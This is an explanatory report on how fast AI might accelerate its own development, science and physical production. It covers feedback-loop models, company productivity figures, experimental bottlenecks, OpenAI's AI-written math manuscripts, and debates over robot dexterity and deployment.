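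The test requires a list of everything that accumulates, such as software efficiency, chips and data, and an estimate for each pair of how much a 1% increase in one raises the yearly additions to the other. These percentages go in a square table, or matrix, whose dominant eigenvalue measures the strength of all the loops combined. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1.

An example with two stocks, software and chips, shows why this matters. Suppose that 1% more of either stock raises yearly additions to that stock by 0.5% and to the other by 0.6%. Growth in either stock alone would slow down, because 0.5 is below 1. But if both stocks rise by 1%, additions to each rise by 1.1%, so the eigenvalue is 1.1 and growth in both accelerates.

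Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When they automate all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that a quantity in its equations becomes infinite. The equations must stop describing the real economy some time before that date.

That 5% is small, so the result looks less dependent on a robot economy than one might expect. The assumption about software is much more demanding, because full automation means that no essential research task still requires a person. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough, but this finding doesn't establish how fast it will advance.

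### The time it takes to go round the loop

Someone has to train an AI before it can help design its successor. Equations like Jones's leave out this delay and have each improvement speed up research immediately. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, calls the time from one AI to its successor the *generation time*, and shows that a singularity is impossible unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

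The doubling times in the earlier example don't account for this. With *r* = 2, they are 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, so the fifth doubling takes about as long as training a new leading model. AI might shorten training, but the smooth curve stops being a good guide at around this point.

Ord stresses that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, a possibility that the standard equation leaves out. Ruling out a singularity is therefore only mildly reassuring. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After one year, efficiency would have risen about a thousandfold. After two years, it would have doubled 36 times, close to Forethought's estimate of the limit.

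He also thinks such models may understate what AI could do. They model a labour explosion, tracking how many AI workers of a given ability a stock of chips can run. But AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent, and presumably would where that achieved more than adding workers.

### How strong is the loop now?

All this describes what might happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial automation of today is already enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

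- the return to research, *r*
- the proportional gain in research effort from a more capable AI
- the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Data on past models suggest that multiplying effective compute by *e*, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 ECI points. With *r* = 1, the loop sustains itself if 6.5 times the gain in research effort per ECI point exceeds 1, which requires a gain above about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from the older model to the newer one raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

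Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The feedback loop is therefore a little under 60% as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

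The 9% is probably an overestimate, because it relies on a self-reported figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Labour is also only one part of research effort. If salaries are about a third of the cost, as one estimate of training costs suggests, even a fourfold gain in labour productivity adds less than 3% per point.

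Other reasonable changes push the result the opposite way. Using Ho's estimate of tenfold yearly algorithmic progress, with its *r* of 2.1, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% average exceeds. The gain per point could also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19%.

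The conclusion that the loop is too weak today is plausible, but the margin isn't large compared with the errors in the inputs. In their METR (2026) note, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

It also doesn't contradict the six-year simulation, and the two papers share an author, the economist Basil Halperin. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate a loop that still depends heavily on people, and they leave out the economic feedback. Davidson and colleagues start with software research fully automated, so the loop could be too weak now and still become strong enough later.

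### What the AI companies report

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies that sell the AI. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures from Anthropic. The amount of code each engineer there merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

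Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is useful groundwork for research, but someone else has already chosen the question and found a method that works.

More code doesn't bring an equal amount of extra progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint inside Anthropic. Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If coding took half of a project's time and AI made it eight times faster, the whole project would go less than twice as fast.

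OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI's researchers find these systems far more useful than they did before. But it measures how much compute goes to AI assistance, and is only weak evidence of how many discoveries result.

Staff surveys have a poor record. In a METR experiment on tools from early 2025, AI made experienced open-source programmers less productive. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the staff survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research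 was fully automated.

AI companies report that, on benchmarks of AI research, their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but fail most complex debugging problems. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

The speed at which new models improve doesn't show how much AI is accelerating AI research, because larger training runs can produce rapid progress without any such feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which improvements already amplify one another across generations of AI before any acceleration is visible. It proposes a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder.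 As with the reproduction number of an epidemic, small effects grow if the number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

To estimate such a number, outsiders would need to know how much each generation of AI contributes to the next. The companies hold that information. Toner and colleagues describe the companies' disclosures as patchy and voluntary, and warn that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

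### Acceleration in some tasks only

AI may help with some parts of its own development far more than with others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI researchers cut the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls to 50.5% of the original amount, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further work on the same process can save at most another 0.5% of the original compute. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

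Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI starts to help with the remaining part of the work. They expect the largest gains where an AI can check its results cheaply, such as when it tries to make an existing model run faster. Testing a new model design is slower and costs more.

AI could therefore get much better at improving algorithms without getting equally better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. They imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields stays slow. Progress might not stay this uneven, because an AI searching only for higher benchmark scores could discover how to learn new skills from very little data, which would be useful in almost every field.

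## Which parts of science can AI speed up, and which must wait for experiments?

AI researchers are a special case because they can test most of their ideas on computers. A biologist who wants to know whether a compound kills tumour cells has to grow the cells first, and faster thinking doesn't make them grow faster. How much AI could speed up a science depends on how much of the work is thinking and how far extra thinking can replace the rest.

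Developing a drug takes both kinds of work:

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Finding and comparing earlier results | Obtaining data that nobody has published |
| Hypothesis | Thinking of possible explanations | Collecting enough data to choose between them |
| Design | Planning the experiment | Buying materials, building new instruments |
| Experiment | Directing laboratory staff or robots | Growing cells, waiting for reactions, queuing for equipment |
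| Analysis | Nearly all of it | Repeating measurements that turn out ambiguous |
| Trial | Planning and paperwork | Getting permission, recruiting patients, seeing how they fare |

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 40 for experiments and 60 for thinking. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 46 weeks. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes 40.6 weeks, and with instant thinking it still takes 40. So faster thinking alone can never make the project more than 2.5 times faster, and the first tenfold improvement brings most of the gain.

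The 40 weeks might shrink too. Say they consist of eight experiments that take five weeks each. If none depends on the results of another, a laboratory with eight sets of equipment could run them all at once, and if thinking took no time, the whole project would take five weeks. If each experiment depends on the one before, extra equipment doesn't help, and the laboratory would have to make each experiment quicker or run fewer of them.

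### What more intelligence can't hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would limit what it could achieve:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
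- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and a much cleverer AI could see only slightly further.
- *Human constraints.* These include the law on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

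Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. It might develop a test on cultured cells that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help design trials that need fewer patients.

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Some discoveries could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least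 ten times as often.

CRISPR does seem to have been delayed by the lack of an idea, but Amodei picked the example with hindsight. In 1990 nobody knew which odd features of bacteria would turn out to be useful, and an AI might have had to test a great many in the laboratory to find out.

He is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. Five or ten years would allow time for several rounds of failure.

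Amodei also expects clinical trials to get shorter. Many are slow because the drug barely works, so researchers need a large number of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, but that was a favourable case because the virus was so widespread that people in the trials soon encountered it. To test a drug against ageing, researchers would have to wait for people to age, unless they found an early sign that reliably predicted the outcome.

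### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, everything invented between 1925 and 2025 would have arrived by 1935, and the first astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929.

Their argument starts with the growth of research effort, which for humans is about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends mean AI companies could run about 25 times as many AIs each year as the year before. The price of matching GPT-3.5, a model from late 2022, dropped 500-fold in under three years, the clearest example of falling cost.

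This growth makes little difference to science while AI does only a small share of research, but that share could rise quickly. If AI did 1% as much research as people, 25-fold annual growth would mean it did 25% as much after one year and more than six times as much after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match human research effort within two decades, and possibly well within one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort, or almost doubling it every year, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, even though training runs have stopped growing and there is no software feedback loop. Over a decade, that is a ten-million-fold increase, which would be enough for more than 300 years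 of progress if research needed only thinking.

To allow for experiments and equipment, they then round the 600 up to 1,000 and multiply by ten. Research effort therefore has to grow 10,000-fold, and even the conservative scenario greatly exceeds that.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that ten times as much thinking can make up for slow experiments. It can't in the 100-week project, where thinking a thousand times faster shortens the work to about 40 weeks and thinking ten million times faster barely shortens it further.

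MacAskill and Moorhouse give separate reasons to expect experiments to hold research back less than they do now. AI would make thinking so abundant that researchers could put enormous effort into planning each experiment and analysing its results. Laboratories would also have strong reasons to buy more equipment, and people could move from desk work to running experiments under the direction of AI scientists, until robots took over that work. They think that with these changes, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Whether they are right depends more on how much experimental work can change in these ways than on the factor of ten million.

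### How much the remaining tasks hold back the rest

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that puts numbers on these limits. (Charles Jones, whose equation describes the software feedback loop, is a different economist.) He divides research into many tasks and takes the rate of progress to be a kind of average of the output *r* from each:

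progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

The parameter θ sets how much a weak task limits overall progress. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI raises one of them to a million. With θ = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and progress rises to about 500,000. With θ = 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and progress rises to 1,000. With θ = −1, it becomes the harmonic mean, and progress rises to just under 2.

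Jones takes θ = −1 as his main example. He assumes that two-thirds of research spending goes to labour, which is about right for the United States and other rich countries, and the rest to machines, materials and buildings. The table shows how much faster research could go if AI became infinitely productive at some of the tasks, where *h* is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI doesn't improve.

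| Tasks at which AI is infinitely productive | *h* | Maximum speed-up (1/*h*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines and materials do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of what machines and materials do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| The same, plus a quarter of researchers' tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| The same, plus half of researchers' tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
| The same, plus 90% of researchers' tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The maximum in the 100-week project was 1/*h*, while Jones gets 1/*h*² because he measures progress per dollar. Once AI does some tasks for almost nothing, a laboratory can spend the savings on the remaining ones, which multiplies the maximum by 1/*h* again. If experiments took 40% of the budget, the maximum would be 6.25 instead of 2.5. This applies only when extra money can speed up the remaining tasks, for example by buying a second microscope, and not when an experiment has to wait for mice to age.

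In Jones's model, making a century of progress in a decade, a tenfold acceleration, requires AI to take over at least roughly half of what human researchers do now, however good it is at those tasks. If it takes over 60%, machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it takes over 80%, about ten times is enough. AI would therefore speed up research much more by learning additional tasks than by getting better at the ones it already does.

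The last three rows of the table are optimistic because they assume that AI also replaces every telescope, centrifuge and laboratory building. If half of the spending on machines and materials instead goes to things AI can't improve, the same formula gives a maximum acceleration of about 18-fold with 90% of researchers' tasks automated, down from 225-fold, and 36-fold with no human researchers left. AI would need to take over about 78% of researchers' tasks, rather than about half, for a tenfold acceleration to be possible.

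Nobody knows θ precisely for any science. Jones relies on estimates he made with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019, which put θ below zero in all of the hundreds of fields they studied and at about −1 in the median field. The estimates come from comparing teams of different people, so they might not apply to machines. Jones also points out that enormous improvements in single tasks have rarely transformed a whole field. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as fast.

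AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is another example. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it has predicted more than 200 million structures, which by some measures would have taken millions of researcher-years in the laboratory. Jones replies, in effect, that drug development hasn't sped up much as a result. Both can be true, because if finding the structure took 5% of drug development time, doing it instantly would make the whole process only about 1.05 times faster.

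But AlphaFold does one task, while Amodei is talking about AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, inventing new methods and telling people what to do in the laboratory. Automation that broad also produces large gains in Jones's model, so AlphaFold's modest effect on drug development isn't strong evidence against such gains.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also disagree with Jones about how to add up progress across fields. They say that the average counts, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for no progress at all in medicine. Jones expects slow fields to hold back the economy, just as slow tasks hold back a project. Which view is right depends on what the century of progress is supposed to contain. Fast fields could supply a century's worth of discoveries, but new theorems would not help patients who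 need a cancer drug.

A much smaller acceleration would still matter a great deal in the long run. Jones points out that if productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's rather than about 15 times.

### Mathematics, where there is no laboratory

All three accounts imply that mathematics should be among the first fields to speed up. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased AI model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

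According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about three hours of the computing power behind ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot. If the 372 problems all came from that list, about one in eleven problems on it led to a claim of full or partial success. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to publish the failures too. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on.

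Most of the manuscripts are still unverified. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

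OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

A computer check doesn't settle everything either. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the computer-checked Lean code didn't match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.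 So the result is probably right, but the computer checked a different argument from the one in the paper.

There are also doubts about how much of the work was new. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress for at least a decade on problems in an earlier set of results. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

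These cases show that proofs now arrive faster than people can check and understand them, a bottleneck that the 100-week project left out. About 216 of the 372 main results (58%) lack a Lean proof. If each took a specialist a month to check, one person would need 18 years to check them all, and a hundred people would need about two months. But for some of these problems, only a handful of people in the world know the subject well enough to check the proofs.

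AI can probably take over much of the checking by writing more of the proofs in Lean. Understanding the proofs is harder to hand over, at least while people still choose the questions. Infobae describes a mathematician who couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If AIs could build on each other's proofs without human help, people's lack of understanding might hardly slow them down. Even with the errors and unreported failures, hundreds of mostly sound results at three hours each would far exceed what human mathematicians produce, and would be good evidence that AI speeds up fields limited by thinking.

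### Can simulation replace experiments?

AI might also shorten the experimental part of a project by making some experiments unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect researchers to replace many experiments in materials science, biochemistry and robotics with simulations, and to get more out of existing data.

Ruling out candidates by simulation can save money without saving much time. If a laboratory tests 200 compounds side by side for four weeks, a simulation that rules out 180 of them makes the work cheaper, but testing the other 20 still takes four weeks. Simulation can save time when the laboratory works in rounds, using the results of each to choose the next compounds, because it may then need fewer rounds. Going from five four-week rounds to two would save twelve weeks. In the 100-week project, if better design cut the eight successive experiments to two, the minimum duration would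 drop from 40 weeks to 10, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 2.5 times to 10 times.

Researchers need measurements to build a simulation, and more measurements to find out where it goes wrong. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. In a field with no such collection of data, researchers might have to run many experiments before simulations could begin to replace them.

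Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI development itself faces a similar limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a discussion with Cotra, he argues that AI agents that do jobs such as booking travel often have to learn from real tasks inside real organisations. Developers have to wait for the data, and customers may not want the AI to make its mistakes on their tasks.

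Cotra answers that AIs might learn most of what they need from other tasks. An AI that had practised ten million times on video games might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. Narayanan agrees that such transfer would count against his view, as would a convincing simulation. He says the best evidence would be a real-world skill that an AI acquired almost entirely in the lab, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

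The same question arises in experimental science, which their conversation didn't cover. An AI biologist may know every published protocol and still have to learn why a procedure fails in one particular laboratory. If that takes thousands of failed attempts, progress will be limited by how fast the laboratory can run them.

Narayanan also distinguishes tasks by how much harm a mistake can do. A bad hypothesis does little harm if a researcher can test it cheaply, so an AI can propose thousands, but a mistake about a dose can injure a patient. Even an excellent simulation of the human body would have to predict many real trials correctly before regulators let it replace one, and those trials would take years to run. Trials are therefore among the hardest parts of medicine to speed up, although a drug with a large and obvious benefit would need a smaller trial.

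### Sciences that need more instruments first

In some fields, researchers can't get the data they need from any existing instrument. Amodei's example is particle physics. He isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better than today's, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. AI could improve the theories, reanalyse data from old collisions and design the new accelerator. But however quickly it finished the design, someone would still have to dig the tunnel, make the magnets and supply the power.

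Astronomy has the same difficulty when a question requires a larger telescope. Much of biology is better placed, because laboratories can buy more of the sequencers and microscopes that already exist, although manufacturers can't supply every laboratory at once. If AI produced ten times as many experiments worth doing, laboratories might want ten times as much equipment. They would wait about 24 years for it if the stock of instruments grew by 10% a year, or a little over three if industry could double the stock every year.

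## How would physical work pass from people to machines?

People would keep doing most physical work until robots were capable and numerous, so the early gains depend on how much AI-directed human labour could raise output. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise output about tenfold.

### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Forethought's estimate multiplies three gains. Each worker becomes about twice as productive, better management makes firms about three times as productive, and about twice as many people do manual work. The product is 12, or roughly ten.

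The estimate of the first gain, a factor of two, is based on research into how much workers in the same job differ in output. In a study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. If performance follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best of 740, produces 1.6 times as much. A similar study implies 1.9 times. The estimate therefore assumes that AI instruction could make everyone slightly better than the best worker in several hundred.

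An AI speaking through an earpiece could keep workers from fitting parts in the wrong order or waiting for a supervisor, but it couldn't make them stronger or give them years of practice with a welding torch. In a forum discussion of the paper, one of its authors granted that instruction alone might not make workers as good as the best. But the studies compare people within one industry and country, and the gain could be larger in poor countries, where many workers have had little training.

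The second gain comes from differences between firms. According to three papers that Davidson and Hadshar cite, raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations multiplies its output by 1.7 to 3.7. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations instead of three because some of the difference between firms comes from things such as better equipment, which AI advice can't quickly change.

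Even so, a factor of three is probably too high for management alone. A firm far above average may also have better machines, a better location or more skilled staff, and staff skill is already included in the first factor. If management explained half of a threefold gap on a logarithmic scale, copying that management would multiply output by √3, or about 1.7.

The third gain requires machines and materials for the new manual workers to use. One reader of the paper pointed out that metalworks and chemical plants typically run day and night already, so he doubted that AI-instructed workers would raise their output much. Most mines also run day and night, though he thought better workers might make more difference there. He estimated that light manufacturing runs about 100 hours a week, a figure he got from an AI model. A week has 168 hours, so running those factories non-stop would raise their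 output by at most 68%, unless the machines also ran faster.

Economists often represent this limit with a formula in which output is proportional to *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.4, where *L* is labour and *K* is machines and buildings. Doubling labour while *K* stays the same multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The table applies this formula to both labour gains and uses the lower figure for management. The exponents are only illustrative, but the result shows how much the estimate depends on having enough equipment.

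| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | With existing machines and a smaller management gain |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Combined | 12 | about 4 |

The same reader thought a tenfold gain was feasible if it meant value instead of quantity. Factories could use their steel for robots, which are worth far more per kilogram than cars or washing machines. Davidson and Hadshar also use a lower figure, a two- to fourfold gain, when they estimate how fast industry could reproduce itself. They say counting the full sixfold gain from workers and firms would be aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly. Fourfold seems a more reasonable guess than tenfold for the first year or two, before industry can build much new equipment.

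People would also have to accept the arrangement. Timothy B. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society this way, with people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doubts people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

### Ten years or fifty?

In a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra said that self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and expand itself without people, would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

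Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall. Lee relies mostly on his experience reporting on robots, which have usually spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see the wheeled robots that a company called Starship was using to deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common.

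Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that the robots needed more engineering to make them reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch wasn't very profitable. He also points to Waymo, whose driverless taxis basically work but will still take years to replace most human drivers. He expects a similar delay of 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities and a fleet of 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

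Starship's delivery robots are a weak guide to how fast companies would install a robot that could do most manual jobs, because such a robot would earn far more than one that delivers food. Waymo is a better comparison, since the taxi market is large and valuable. But Damon Binder, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, attributes Waymo's slow expansion to software that isn't very intelligent. Waymo has to map each new city and build custom software for it, and a driver with human-level intelligence would need neither. If he is right, Waymo's record is little help in predicting how fast robots would spread once AI reached that level.

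### Brains or bodies?

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but Cotra thinks they aren't very useful, mainly because their software is poor. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands.

One way to separate the two problems is to have a person control the robot. If a skilled operator can do a job through the robot, its body is good enough for that job and only the control still needs to be automated. If the operator fails, the fault may lie with the body, or with how little the operator can see and feel. Binder looked at recordings of such sessions, which companies and universities collect to train AI. The robots managed a wide range of light household and tabletop work with grippers much simpler than a human hand. The recordings contain few examples of robots using tools or applying much force.

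Robot bodies needn't be expensive. In a discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, a reader described a remote-controlled robot that could cook a meal, which students had built from about $30,000 of parts.

Binder also estimated how much of the work requires a body at all. He took the American economy, replaced its workers with chips and robots, and calculated which industries it would need in order to reproduce itself. Most consumer services disappeared. He then used O*NET, a US database of occupations, to break the remaining jobs into tasks:

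| Kind of task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | about 53% |
| Operating a machine such as a crane or truck | 6% |
| Inspecting and measuring | 8% |
| Moving about and using the hands | 33% |

Factory occupations account for about half of the manual work, and outdoor work such as construction accounts for 32%. Maintenance and repair occupations account for 18%, which is only about 6% of all the tasks in this economy. But Binder considers them particularly hard to automate, because each breakdown is different and the broken part is often awkward to reach.

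These shares measure how much labour each kind of task takes, not how much production depends on it. A factory where robots did everything except repairs would stop when something important broke. For outdoor work, Binder relies mostly on the observation that construction involves large pieces and heavy machinery. He hasn't checked each task to see whether a machine could already do it.

### Hands and touch

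The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robot companies are collecting the wrong data, because video doesn't record what people feel as they use their hands. Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoids on such videos, hoping that enough footage will teach a robot dexterity, just as enough text taught language models to write.

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, the task took about four times as long. She dropped a match, failed to pick it up and struggled to turn another the right way round.

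Brooks thinks the success of machine learning in speech and vision gives little reason for optimism about robot dexterity. Engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit sound and pictures, so they knew which parts of the signal people needed. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. He also doubts that a robot can learn dexterity by linking each sensation directly to a movement, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

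Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human hand but thinks most production doesn't need one that does. People who have lost an arm use a split hook to farm, weld and work in construction, even though it has only two rigid fingers, operated by a cable, and gives almost no sense of touch. Engineers can also mount a welding torch or screwdriver directly on a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip a handle. Where a job still needs delicate fingers, they can often redesign the product or the process. For example, a robot can squeeze out a line of sealant instead of peeling and sticking a gasket.

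The match experiment gives some support to both of them. The woman lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, so touch there wasn't essential. If a robot took four times as long as a person but worked 168 hours a week instead of 40, it could light about as many matches. Brooks told a reader who made a similar point about slow robots that speed wasn't his concern, because he thinks robots trained by current methods won't learn the tasks at all. The woman also had a lifetime of experience with matches and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. And as Brooks points out, sight doesn't help someone feeling for an object at the bottom of a bag.

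Much of the disagreement arises because Brooks and Binder are discussing different goals. Brooks is criticising companies that promise a humanoid that can step into any manual job without changes to the workplace. Binder is describing new factories that engineers design around the abilities of machines. Clumsy hands would ruin the plan for humanoids but might be good enough for the new factories. Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to have, say, bigger knobs.

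Binder admits that neither approach has worked for one common factory job. Workers still assemble wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and other machines, almost entirely by hand. Machines can cut, strip and join the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, because cables bend unpredictably and nearly every design is different.

### What robots do outside demonstrations

In 2025, Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, published a list of fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old could do but robots couldn't, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Brooks cited them as evidence of how much robots still had to improve. Within a few months, according to Binder, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder set, which robots haven't completed.

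This is evidence against the idea that robots need humanlike touch for such tasks. But it doesn't address Brooks's complaint that robots learn the task in the video and then fail at slightly different ones. The company can also choose the setting for a demonstration and prepare for it.

*Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding agents developed the control software for real robots by themselves. The robots reached a 99% success rate at tasks such as placing pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. Groups of agents did better than single agents. This is good evidence that AI can take over some of the engineering that makes robots expensive to install, though the robots worked at dedicated test stations.

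A factory robot with a 99% success rate that performs one operation a minute, day and night, would fail about 14 times a day. If a product needed 50 such operations in a row, only about 60% of the products would come out right unless the robot noticed and corrected its mistakes. Binder argues that an intelligent AI would do this, and that a process which works 99.9% of the time is fine if the AI can deal with the exceptions. Current industrial arms mostly can't, because they repeat movements that engineers programmed in advance.

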